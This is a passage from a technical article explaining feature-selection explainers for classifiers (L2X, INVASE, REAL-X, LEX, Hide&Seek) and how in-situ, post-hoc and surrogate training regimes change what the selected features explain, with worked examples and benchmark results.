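# In-situ, post-hoc and surrogate training of explainers that select input features

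## How a feature-selection explainer works

A classifier turns an input, such as a text, an image or a patient's record, into a prediction, usually without indicating which parts of the input the prediction is based on. A feature-selection explainer is a neural network that tries to identify those parts. For each input, it selects a few features (words, image patches, laboratory values) that should be enough to arrive at the prediction, and these features alone are the explanation.

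*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, an early explainer of this kind, and tested it on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The reviews average 231 words, and the classifier gets about 90% of them right. L2X selects ten words from each review.

A review, padded or cut to 400 words, first enters the *selector*, a network that outputs a score for every word position. The scores determine a *mask*, a string of 400 zeros and ones, with ones at the ten positions to keep. The next network expects a full-size input, so the other 390 positions must be filled. The rule for filling them is the *imputation*, and L2X replaces the numbers representing each of those words with zeros. The filled-in review goes to the *predictor*, which outputs a probability for each verdict. Training compares this output with a *target*, here the classifier's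 own verdict on the whole review, and adjusts the selector towards masks whose ten words let the predictor match it. Without some limit on how much the selector keeps, training would give it no incentive to leave any words out. L2X therefore fixes the number of words at ten, while other methods add a *sparsity penalty* for each kept feature.

To check the result, Chen and colleagues gave the original classifier only the ten chosen words, with zeros elsewhere. Its prediction matched the one it made from the full review in 90.8% of cases. On 500 reviews, crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the full reviews. These figures show that the ten words are usually enough to recover the classifier's prediction, but not that the classifier relied on those words. The designer also chooses the unit of selection.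 In the same paper, L2X picks one sentence per review for a second classifier, and four of the 49 patches in each image of a handwritten digit.

### Selection per input, and what an explanation costs

Feature selection is much older than its use for explanation. Classical methods such as the lasso choose one set of features for a whole dataset and permanently remove the rest from the model. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, call this static selection and contrast it with dynamic selection, where a feature that is irrelevant for one input can matter for another. A static method might select "boring" as a useful word across the 25,000 training reviews, but that does not help explain a prediction on a review that doesn't contain the word.

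LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, also explain one input at a time, but they start from scratch for each input. LIME generates random variants of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the change in the output when the feature is added to those already included, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. A trained selector needs one forward pass per explanation, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, need thousands of model evaluations, according to Chen and colleagues.

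Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call methods with a trained selector "amortized", because the training time is spread over all later explanations. When Chen and colleagues timed 10,000 explanations on a single graphics processor, L2X was faster than LIME and SHAP even with its training time included. For a handful of inputs, training would take up most of the time and L2X would probably lose this advantage. The selector's choice of features for a new input is also a network's prediction, so it can be wrong.

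### The common objective

Jethani and colleagues give a general form for what these methods maximise. In slightly different letters it reads:

E[ log q(y | x̃) − λ R(z) ]

Here x is the input, a list of D features, and y is the target. The mask z is a list of D zeros and ones. The selector assigns a probability s(z | x) to every mask, and training draws z from that distribution. The imputed input x̃ equals x wherever z has a one and holds a fill-in value elsewhere. q(y | x̃) is the probability that the predictor gives to the target when it receives x̃. R(z) grows with the number of kept features, and in most methods it equals that number. The weight λ, which is zero or larger, sets how strongly training penalizes kept features. E is the average over the training examples, the masks drawn for each example, and the fill-in values where these are random.

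λ sets how much an extra word must raise the logarithm of the right verdict's probability to be worth keeping. Suppose the predictor gives the right verdict a probability of 0.90 with ten words and 0.91 with an eleventh. The eleventh word raises the logarithm by about 0.011, so it is worth keeping if λ is 0.01 but not if λ is 0.02.

The training objective uses the logarithm of the probability, rather than the share of correct answers, because the ideal mask leaves the distribution of the target unchanged: p(y | kept features) = p(y | x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the average shortfall from this ideal as E[log p(y | x)] − E[log p(y | kept features)]. The first term does not involve the selector (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026, *Hide&Seek*), so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the expected log-probability.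 The true p(y | kept features) is unknown, so the predictor q is used in its place, and the result depends heavily on how well q approximates it.

When λ is zero, a selector can satisfy the objective by keeping every feature of every input, which explains nothing. One way to prevent this is to allow only masks with exactly k ones, or at most k, as L2X does. This k is easy to interpret ("ten words"), but it is the same for every input, however simple or complicated. The alternative is to have the selector output a separate keep-probability for each feature, sample each mask entry independently, and rely on λ to limit how many features are kept. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar) and REAL-X (Jethani and colleagues) both do this, so the number of kept features can vary between inputs.

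Nobody can tell in advance how many features a given λ will leave. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) tried ten values between 0.01 and 100 on one image dataset and found that the same λ led to very different shares of kept pixels under different imputations. For their main comparisons, they fixed the share instead. On real data, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest features while accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a model with full inputs. Ellinson and colleagues increased the penalty weight during training with the square of the elapsed time, so that it reaches a quarter of its final value halfway through. They did this because a strong penalty at the start can trap training in a poor solution.

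### What to put in the place of removed features

The example dataset covers people of all ages and has three features: age in years, height in centimetres and European shoe size. The input is a four-year-old, x = (4, 104, 27), and the mask z = (1, 0, 0) keeps only the age. The numbers below are invented, but each row follows a rule used in practice.

| Imputation | Rule for height and shoe size | Possible result |
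|---|---|---|
| Constant, zeros | Always 0 | (4, 0, 0) |
| Constant, averages | The dataset's mean values | (4, 165, 40) |
| Marginal | Both values from one randomly drawn person | (4, 178, 43) |
| Product of marginals | Each value from a different randomly drawn person | (4, 178, 25) |
| Conditional | Both values from a randomly drawn four-year-old | (4, 101, 26) |

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives formulas for these rules, where S is the set of kept features and x_S their values. Constant imputation evaluates the model once, with x_S and a fixed default r for the missing features. Marginal imputation averages the model's output over draws of the missing features from p(X_rest), their distribution across all the data. Conditional imputation averages over draws from p(X_rest | x_S), their distribution among cases that share the kept values.

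Only the last row of the table describes a plausible child. A model that was never trained on a four-year-old 178 centimetres tall may output anything for one. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to checks that feed a classifier an input with most of its features blanked out, as in the film-review test. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional imputation is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. It is also the hardest to do, because it requires the distribution of any group of features given any other group. SHAP's definition allows conditional draws, for example, but Kernel SHAP, its practical implementation, falls back on marginal ones. Senetaire and colleagues approximate the conditional distribution with models fitted to the data beforehand, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

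The meaning of a constant that replaces a masked feature depends on how the predictor was trained. An ordinary classifier treats a height of zero as an actual height. A predictor trained on masked inputs can learn to treat zero as a sign that the value is missing, and L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all rely on this. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the range of the data, so that no real value is mistaken for a missing one. The evidence for this advice is mixed. On synthetic data with normally distributed features, Senetaire and colleagues varied the constant from −10 to 9, and the quality of the selections fell sharply once it lay outside the interval from −1 to 1. On a dataset of paired images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a constant of 3 worked best and 0 did badly.

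### Training through a random mask

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the objective changes with each of the selector's weights, but differentiating through a sampled mask doesn't give that rate. Say the selector gives a word a keep-probability of 0.60. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.60. Raising the probability to 0.61 rarely changes the outcome, so the derivative of the mask is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. *Gumbel-softmax relaxation* replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve, so a mask entry may be 0.93 instead of 1 and gradients can pass through it. These gradients vary little from draw to draw, but they are biased because they are computed for fractional masks. A "temperature" controls the steepness of the curve, and lowering it reduces the bias but increases the noise without limit. *Score-function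 gradients*, also known as REINFORCE, keep the hard masks. They multiply a sampled mask's score by the gradient of log s(z | x), which raises the probability of masks that score well. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) starts from the score-function estimate, subtracts the matching estimate for the relaxed mask, and adds the same quantity back, computed through the smooth curve. The two score-function estimates fluctuate together, so the subtraction cancels much of the noise, and adding the quantity back keeps the average correct.

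Tucker and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with a one-parameter problem. A coin b lands on 0 or 1, and the task is to set its probability to minimize the average of (b − 0.45)². The best coin always lands on 0. Training with the relaxation produced a coin that is still random, presumably because a fractional b near 0.45 makes the loss almost zero, whereas a real coin can only land on 0 or 1. The unbiased estimators all found the best coin. A lower temperature would also have worked here, and REBAR needs twice the computation per step.

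The choice of estimator seems to matter less for explainers than this might suggest. Senetaire and colleagues swapped between the three estimators on their paired-image dataset and obtained similar predictions and selections, although the share of features selected at a given λ changed.

L2X can produce a mask with fewer than k features because it draws k features independently and may draw the same one twice. In *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019), L2X's selection from one review cut the sentiment model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.52. Sampling a relaxed subset as a whole improved agreement with the model by up to one percent. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) draws masks with exactly k features and uses each feature's exact probability of being in the mask for the gradient, which lowers both bias and variance compared with earlier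 estimators. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2024) returns to score-function gradients and adds noise reduction. Its results are competitive, and its method also works when the predictor has no gradients.

Ellinson and colleagues avoid sampling the mask. For a mask entry of 0.7, their method, Hide&Seek, blends 70% of the real value with 30% of a random draw from that feature's marginal distribution, so ordinary gradients suffice. This works because a marginal draw does not depend on the mask. Senetaire and colleagues instead use conditional draws, which depend on which features are present, so they impute with hard masks and use the relaxation only to compute gradients.

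### One likelihood behind several methods

The methods in this family have different starting points. Chen and colleagues aimed to maximise the mutual information between the kept features and the model's output. INVASE and REAL-X start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An older text method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola looks for short, coherent passages that support a prediction, and penalises masks for switching between kept and dropped words. Senetaire and colleagues showed that all four maximise a lower bound on the same kind of quantity, the penalised likelihood of a model they call LEX.

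LEX treats the mask as a hidden variable. Its probability for y given x is the predictor's output averaged over all the masks that the selector might draw and all the values that the imputation might fill in: E[ q(y | x̃) ]. The log-likelihood of one training example is the logarithm of this average, whereas the common objective contains the average of the logarithms. Jensen's inequality relates the two. Because the logarithm curves downwards, for any fixed x and y

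E[ log q(y | x̃) ] ≤ log E[ q(y | x̃) ].

Summing over the training examples and subtracting the same penalty λ E[R(z)] from both sides gives the result. For example, suppose the selector draws one of two masks with equal probability, and the predictor gives the target a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The average logarithm is about −1.20, and the logarithm of the average is about −0.69. The two values are equal when the predictor gives the target the same probability under every mask the selector draws, as it does with a constant imputation once the selector always draws the same mask.

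The proof does not depend on where y comes from. It may be a label in the data or the output of a model, and that choice, together with the choice of which networks to train, is what separates the four training regimes. For REAL-X the bound covers the selector only, since the predictor trains on an objective of its own. With these qualifications, the methods become different settings of the same few components:

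| Method | Mask | Sparsity | Removed features | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | k draws, combined | Fixed k | Zeros | Gumbel-softmax |
| INVASE | Independent entries | Penalty λ | Zeros | Score function |
| REAL-X | Independent entries | Penalty λ | Zeros | REBAR |
| LEX, main experiments | Fixed share of features | Fixed share | Several rules compared, including random draws | REBAR |
| Hide&Seek | Fractions, no sampling | Penalty λ, rising during training | Marginal draws, blended in | Ordinary |

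Senetaire and colleagues also use the likelihood view to tighten the bound. They draw several masks for each example and average the predictor's outputs before taking the logarithm. The gap between the bound and the true likelihood shrinks in proportion to one over the number of masks, and they use ten in their experiments.

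## Four training regimes and what each one's explanation describes

The training target can be a label or a model's output, and the predictor can be a new network trained alongside the selector or an existing classifier kept fixed. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish the four resulting regimes. They call training on labels *in-situ* and training on a model's output *post-hoc*.

| | Target: labels in the data | Target: a model's output |
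|---|---|---|
| Predictor learns | Free in-situ | Surrogate post-hoc |
| Predictor stays fixed | Fixed-predictor in-situ | Self post-hoc |

In self post-hoc training, the same classifier supplies the target and serves as the predictor. In surrogate post-hoc training, the black box supplies the target, and a new predictor, the surrogate, learns to reproduce it from masked inputs.

Senetaire and colleagues cite Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* (2020), a different work from the Treviso and Martins paper with the same main title, for the distinction between the columns. Watson and Floridi distinguish the joint distribution of inputs and real outcomes, P(X, Y), from that of the same inputs and a model's predictions, P(X, Ŷ). They hold that interpretable machine learning is about P(X, Ŷ), because it tries to explain the algorithm and not the natural or social phenomenon that the algorithm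 predicts. They compare this to a physicist who explains the motion of billiard balls by Newtonian mechanics. The theory is strictly speaking false, so she has not given the true reason why the balls move as they do, but she understands the theory and can apply it.

### The four objectives

Let f be the given classifier or black box and q a predictor that training can change. As before, s is the selector, z the mask and x̃ the imputed input.

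- Free in-situ training adjusts s and q to maximise E[ log q(y | x̃) − λ R(z) ], with y taken from the data. The explanation is about the data: it names features from which a newly trained predictor can tell the label.
- Fixed-predictor in-situ training adjusts only s to maximise E[ log f(y | x̃) − λ R(z) ], again with y from the data. The explanation is about the combined system of selector and classifier, and not about how the classifier works on its own.
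- Self post-hoc training adjusts only s to maximise E[ log f(y | x̃) − λ R(z) ], with y drawn from f(y | x). The explanation is about the classifier: it names features from which f can recover the output it gives for the full input.
- Surrogate post-hoc training adjusts s and q to maximise E[ log q(y | x̃) − λ R(z) ], with y drawn from f(y | x). The explanation is about an imitation of f, and it carries over to f only as far as the imitation is good.

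Drawing y from f(y | x) means picking a class at random according to the model's probabilities for the full input. L2X skips the draw and weights the logarithm for each class by that class's probability, which gives the same result on average with less noise.

The two objectives with a fixed predictor differ only in the source of the target y. This difference matters a lot but is easy to miss, because both objectives give masked inputs to the same classifier f and return a selector for it. A user who receives only the selector cannot tell which target it learned from.

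### One example in all four regimes

Consider a dataset with two features. The first, x1, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second, x2, equals x1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the other value. The label always equals x1. For example, x1 could be a laboratory result and x2 a hand-typed copy with an error in one record out of ten. The given classifier f uses only x2. It assigns probability 0.9 to the class equal to x2 and 0.1 to the other class. It is right on 90% of inputs, so its confidence is well calibrated.

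The explainer must keep exactly one feature, so the sparsity penalty is the same for every mask. Conditional imputation fills in the other feature. The predictor gets information only from the kept feature's value, not from which feature the selector kept. As in LEX, the calculation averages the predictor's probabilities over the possible fill-ins and then takes the logarithm. The loss is minus the natural logarithm, so a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.

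**Free in-situ.** From x1, the best predictor puts a probability of 1 on the right class, for a loss of 0. From x2, it can do no better than 0.9 on the class equal to x2, which is the right class nine times out of ten:

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

Even on inputs where the copy is correct, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 if the selector keeps x2 and 0 if it keeps x1, so the selector keeps x1 for every input.

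**Fixed-predictor in-situ.** The predictor is now f. If the selector keeps x2, f puts its usual 0.9 on the class equal to x2. If the selector keeps x1, the imputation has to supply a value for x2. That value equals x1 nine times out of ten, and f puts 0.9 on whichever value comes up. The class equal to x1, which is the right one, receives on average

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When the features agree, keeping x2 gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and keeping x1 gives it 0.82, so the selector keeps x2. When they differ, keeping x2 gives the right class only 0.1 and keeping x1 still gives it 0.82, so the selector keeps x1.

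In both cases the right class gets more than half of the probability, so the combined system is always right, whereas f alone is right 90% of the time. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.198 ≈ 0.115, compared with 0.325 for f on full inputs. The selector accounts for all the improvement. On the full input (1, 0), f wrongly gives class 0 a probability of 0.9. The selector hides the faulty copy, the imputation usually replaces it with a 1, and f then gives class 1 the higher probability.

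So for one input in ten, the explanation selects a feature that f never uses. These are exactly the inputs that f gets wrong when given the full record. Someone investigating the classifier's errors would find x1 listed as the reason for a correct prediction that f doesn't make. The explanation accurately describes the combined system, which does depend on x1.

**Self post-hoc.** The target is now f's own output, with 0.9 on the class equal to x2 and 0.1 on the other. Keeping x2 reproduces this output exactly. The loss is still 0.325, but that is the randomness of the target itself and no mask can go below it. Keeping x1 makes f's average output 0.82 for the class equal to x1 and 0.18 for the other, and the losses are

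features agree: −0.9 ln 0.82 − 0.1 ln 0.18 ≈ 0.179 + 0.171 = 0.350

features differ: −0.9 ln 0.18 − 0.1 ln 0.82 ≈ 1.543 + 0.020 = 1.563

Both are above 0.325, so the selector always keeps x2. The margin is small when the features agree, because x1 then predicts f's output nearly as well as x2 does.

**Surrogate post-hoc.** A well-trained surrogate gives the same 0.9 and 0.82, because the best prediction of f's output from x1 alone is the average of that output over all inputs with that x1. The selector therefore makes the same comparison and always keeps x2.

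| Regime | Kept when x1 = x2 (90% of inputs) | Kept when x1 ≠ x2 (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | x1 | x1 | 0 |
| Fixed-predictor in-situ | x2 | x1 | 0.115 |
| Self post-hoc | x2 | x2 | 0.325 |
| Surrogate post-hoc | x2 | x2 | 0.325 |

Losses are comparable only between regimes with the same target. Both post-hoc selectors predict f as well as a selector can, and their higher losses do not make them worse than the fixed-predictor selector.

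The two post-hoc regimes give the same result here because the surrogate is ideal and the imputation uses the exact conditional distribution. In practice, a surrogate is a second network with its own errors, and a fixed classifier must classify imputed inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Is post-hoc training just in-situ training with other labels?

Senetaire and colleagues point out that each post-hoc regime is equivalent to an in-situ regime on an altered dataset, which keeps the original inputs but replaces their labels with ones drawn from the model. Fixed-predictor in-situ training on the altered dataset is the same as self post-hoc training on the original, and free in-situ training on the altered dataset is the same as surrogate post-hoc training.

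The two-feature example bears out the equivalence. Relabelling with draws from f leaves a label unchanged with probability 0.82, so about 18% of the labels flip. A free in-situ predictor can now guess the new label from x2 with probability 0.9, at a loss of 0.325. From x1 it can guess with probability 0.82, at a loss of

−0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18 ≈ 0.163 + 0.309 = 0.471

The selector switches from x1 to x2 on every input, which is the surrogate post-hoc result. The optimisation is the same in both cases because the inputs, the distribution of the target and the loss are the same. The same code runs both regimes, and any theorem about the optimum of one holds for the other. Jethani and colleagues rely on this when they state their results for a general distribution F(y | x), which may be either the population that the data come from or a trained model. Their warning that the mask can encode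 the answer for a jointly trained predictor therefore applies in both columns.

Relabelling changes what the explanation describes, because the new dataset records f's behaviour. The feature x2 is enough to predict f's output, but not the patient's actual result. A doctor who wants to know which field in the record to trust and an engineer who wants to know which field the software reads would therefore need different answers, even if they ran the same program on the same inputs.

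Real labels are often scarce, and each input usually has only one. A fitted model, by contrast, returns an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and at low cost, which is why Watson and Floridi call such models "forthcoming". Post-hoc training can therefore use unlabelled inputs and take the model's full set of probabilities as the target, but only while researchers can query the model. They could not query COMPAS, a proprietary program that courts in several US states use to predict reoffending, so they had to work backwards from a dataset of recorded predictions. Later studies of the same dataset disagreed about how much the program relies on race.

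In-situ and post-hoc training coincide when the model equals the true conditional distribution, f(y | x) = p(y | x). Relabelling then leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged, so the free in-situ and surrogate post-hoc regimes solve the same problem. The fixed-predictor regimes also solve it if they use conditional imputation, because averaging p(y | x) over draws of the missing features given the kept ones yields p(y | kept features), which is also what the best trained predictor outputs. In the example, all four selectors keep x1 when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the class equal to x1.

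High classifier accuracy does not guarantee that the explanations agree. Suppose the copy is wrong in one record out of a hundred and f puts 0.99 on the class equal to x2, so that f is right 99% of the time. Free in-situ training still keeps x1 for every input, at a loss of 0 against 0.056 for x2. Post-hoc training still keeps x2 for every input, because x2 determines f's output and x1 only gives 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.980. The explanations disagree as completely as before, even though the classifier makes a tenth as many errors.

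Explanations can agree even when the model does not match the data. For example, a classifier that assigns a probability of only 0.7 to the class equal to x1 is badly underconfident, but post-hoc training still selects x1 to explain its predictions, just as in-situ training selects x1 to explain the labels.

This matters for scientific uses, where people explain a model to learn about the world. Watson and Floridi treat this kind of discovery as indirect. It assumes that a model that performs well has probably learned something valuable about its subject. In the example that assumption is correct, because x2 carries information about the label, but a post-hoc explanation would still direct a researcher to the copy and never to the original.

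In-situ training has its own limit, because its explanations of "the data" describe the dataset as someone collected it. In another of Watson and Floridi's cases, an image classifier learned to recognise horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set and on no others. It was 100% accurate on those pictures but mislabelled every horse in a later test set. A free in-situ explainer trained on the same pictures could also have picked the watermark, because the watermark predicts the label perfectly there.

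### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

A dispute about Shapley values involves the same tension. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out the dispute using linear models. (Hugh Chen, the first author, is not the Chen of the L2X paper.) Computing a Shapley value requires the model's output when only some features are known. The *observational* version fills in the unknown features by conditional imputation, and the *interventional* version uses marginal imputation.

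Critics object that the observational version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, and that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, because the interventional version is true to the model and the observational version is true to the data.

The paper demonstrates the first objection on health survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body mass index. Interventional values for body mass index are zero, because in a linear model each value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Observational values give body mass index some of the credit and the other features less. The paper considers this useful because observational values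 can reveal when a model depends on a deliberately excluded sensitive feature through its correlates.

Two further experiments are meant to show each version at its best. In the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average, in the order of their Shapley values. The interventional order reduced the predicted risk far more. This result was close to certain in advance because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is the change in the score from setting that feature to its average, as the researchers more or less acknowledge.

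The gene experiment is more informative. It used real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. A lasso was fitted to these data, and the genes were ranked by their average Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because a lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and observational values spread the credit over the whole group. An elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. This took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours.

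The distinction between "true to the data" and "true to the model" is different from the distinction between in-situ and post-hoc training. Both kinds of Shapley value in these experiments are post-hoc because they explain a model's output. They differ in their imputation, whereas the training regimes differ in the target and in whether the predictor can change.

The two-feature example isolates the effect of imputation. For the input (1, 0), f gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, down from an average of 0.5 over the whole dataset, so the two Shapley values must add up to −0.4. With marginal imputation, x1 gets 0 because f doesn't use it, and x2 gets the full −0.4. With conditional imputation, revealing x1 first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.82, and revealing it after x2 changes nothing. The average of these two changes gives x1 a value of +0.16, so x1 appears to support class 1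 even though f doesn't use it, and x2 gets −0.56.

Marginal imputation does not repair the fixed-predictor in-situ explanation, however. If the selector keeps x1 and the imputation draws x2 from the whole dataset, f gives the right class a probability of 0.5 on average. When the features differ, this is still better than the 0.1 that f gives when the selector keeps x2. The selector therefore still selects x1 on one input in ten, because it is trained to match the label and f's prediction from the copy is wrong on those inputs. The combined system is no longer always right, since it can only guess on them.

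A post-hoc target also doesn't guarantee that the selector keeps features the classifier reads. Suppose a classifier reads three copies of x1, each flipped independently with probability 0.1, and gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of copies that equal 1. When every input is 1, it outputs 0.9. Given x1 alone, each copy is 1 with probability 0.9, so the expected output is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Given one copy alone, each of the other two matches it with probability 0.82, so the expected share of ones is (1 + 0.82 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.88 and the expected output is 0.804. Since 0.82 is closer to 0.9, self post-hoc training with conditional imputation keeps x1, which the classifier never reads. With marginal imputation, x1 gives 0.5 and a single copy gives about 0.633, so the selector keeps a copy.

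If an explanation should include only features the model uses, the explainer needs a post-hoc target (the trained model's output) and an imputation method that breaks the correlations between features, which produces unrealistic inputs. Surrogate post-hoc training cannot easily provide such an explanation, because the surrogate learns the model's average output over inputs that share the kept features. Its predictions therefore reflect the correlations in the data, whatever constant replaces the removed features.

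The gene experiment also does not directly support using in-situ selectors. Free in-situ training does suit a biologist who wants to know which genes drive a response, because that question is about labels, which the training addresses without going through a given model. But spreading credit over all the correlated genes is what helped in the experiment, and training a selector under a strict limit does not reward that. The selector would probably behave more like the lasso, keeping one gene of a group and dropping the others as redundant.

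The dispute continued after the 2020 paper. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial and computes Shapley values both ways for prediction tasks on US census data.

### Where the published methods belong

Papers do not always state their regime, but readers can identify it by checking which distribution y comes from in the loss and which networks the optimiser updates.

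L2X is a surrogate post-hoc method. Chen and colleagues define the model to be explained as the conditional distribution of the response given the input, and they train a new predictor together with the selector. Rationale selection, the text method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, is a free in-situ method. It also trains a selector and a predictor together, but on labels from the data.

INVASE is harder to place. The table of existing methods in Senetaire and colleagues' paper lists it as surrogate post-hoc, the same as L2X. Their appendix, however, writes its loss as an average over inputs and labels from the data distribution, with no black-box model anywhere. The original method, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) introduced in *INVASE*, agrees with the appendix. A 2021 summary of *INVASE* that reproduces its equations has labels drawn jointly with the inputs, and the following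 estimate of the loss for one example and mask:

−[ Σ y_i log (predictor's probability of class i) − Σ y_i log (baseline's probability of class i) ]

Here y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The *baseline* is a third network, which sees the full input and estimates p(y | x). Its term reduces the noise in the gradients, and it doesn't change the optimum because it does not depend on the mask or the predictor's weights. The selector and the predictor both train on labels, and judged by its loss, INVASE is free in-situ. The baseline may be a source of the confusion, since INVASE minimises the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | kept features), which can make the predictor seem to imitate the baseline.

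A user could replace the labels with a model's outputs, which would turn INVASE into a surrogate post-hoc method. The table entry may reflect that use. The software package that Yoon and colleagues' laboratory later released takes an already trained model as well as training labels, so a user could easily assume that its explanations are about that model.

REAL-X raises a different difficulty because its predictor is trained, but the selector's choices never influence it. The predictor learns from random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, so for the purpose of training the selector, it is equivalent to a classifier given in advance. Senetaire and colleagues therefore list REAL-X as either fixed-predictor in-situ or surrogate post-hoc, depending on the target.

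When REAL-X is trained on labels, though, its explanations differ in kind from those of an ordinary fixed classifier. In the two-feature example, its predictor learns that x1 gives the answer with certainty and x2 with probability 0.9, so its selector keeps x1 for every input, as in the free in-situ regime. The mixed selections in the fixed-predictor regime came from a classifier that ignored x1, and REAL-X has no such classifier. The explanations therefore depend as much on what a fixed predictor learned before it was fixed as on the fact that it no longer changes.

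| Method | Target in the published loss | Predictor | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Model's output | Learns with the selector | Surrogate post-hoc |
| Rationale selection | Labels | Learns with the selector | Free in-situ |
| INVASE | Labels | Learns with the selector | Free in-situ by its loss; surrogate post-hoc in Senetaire and colleagues' table |
| REAL-X | Labels or model's output | Learns separately, from random masks | Fixed-predictor in-situ or surrogate post-hoc |
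| Hide&Seek | Labels or model's output | Learns with the selector | Free in-situ or surrogate post-hoc |

Ellinson and colleagues present Hide&Seek as a tool for interpreting both labelled data and the predictions of black-box models, so it covers the top row of the scheme.

None of the methods in the table is self post-hoc. Jethani and colleagues mention two methods that keep the original predictor, one by Dabkowski and Gal and one by Schwab and Karlen. Both therefore belong in the bottom row, and their column depends on whether the selector's training compares the classifier's output on the masked input with the label or with its output on the full input. In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian choose the features with the greatest causal effect on a black-box image classifier's output. Their method explains the model, so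 it belongs on the post-hoc side.

The training regime also affects how to read benchmark scores. Senetaire and colleagues trained LEX in-situ on images that pair a handwritten digit with a picture of clothing, where the label is the digit. They compared its selections with those of LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP (a network trained to predict Shapley values), which all explained a separate classifier with about 97% accuracy. Selected pixels in the clothing half counted as errors, and LEX made fewer errors than the other three methods when it selected about 10% of the pixels.

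This is a fair test of whether a method finds the part of the image that determines the label. For the three post-hoc methods, however, it doesn't distinguish bad explanations from accurate ones. When a method selects a pixel in the clothing half, the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may use that pixel, for instance to determine which half contains the digit. In the two-feature example, where the label is x1 by construction, such a benchmark would score both post-hoc selectors zero, although each selects the only feature that f uses.

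## Training the selector and the classifier together on data labels

Free in-situ training produces a new classifier, made up of the selector and the predictor, rather than explaining an existing one. Each prediction comes with the features that the predictor received.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the first such system for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They call the selector a generator, the predictor an encoder and the kept words a *rationale*. Researchers working on text still call the approach *rationalization*.

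### Rationale selection on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues' main task is to predict how many stars a reviewer gave one aspect of a beer, such as its smell, from a review that discusses several aspects. A recurrent network reads the review in both directions and gives each word a keep-probability. In the simpler version of the selector, the draws for different words are independent. In the other version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs a rating ŷ between 0 and 1. The cost of a sampled mask z is

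(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where y is the reviewer's own rating on the same scale. The second term charges for every kept word, and the third for every switch between kept and dropped words. Score-function gradients update the selector, and ordinary gradients update the predictor.

The researchers set λ₂ to twice λ₁, with λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" in the middle of a review adds 0.003 to the loss, 0.0018 for its six words and 0.0012 for two switches. Six isolated words need twelve switches and add 0.009. An error of half a star adds 0.01, so the penalty for isolated words is large enough to train the selector to keep phrases together.

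The data came from the website BeerAdvocate, where reviews average 145 words. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and the average correlation between ratings of different aspects was 63.5%. A passage about taste could therefore predict the smell rating fairly well. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues picked 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They did not use taste as a target because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%.

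The test used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. Training never used these annotations. The table gives the percentage of kept words that fell in a sentence about the right aspect. All methods kept 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
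| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, dependent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

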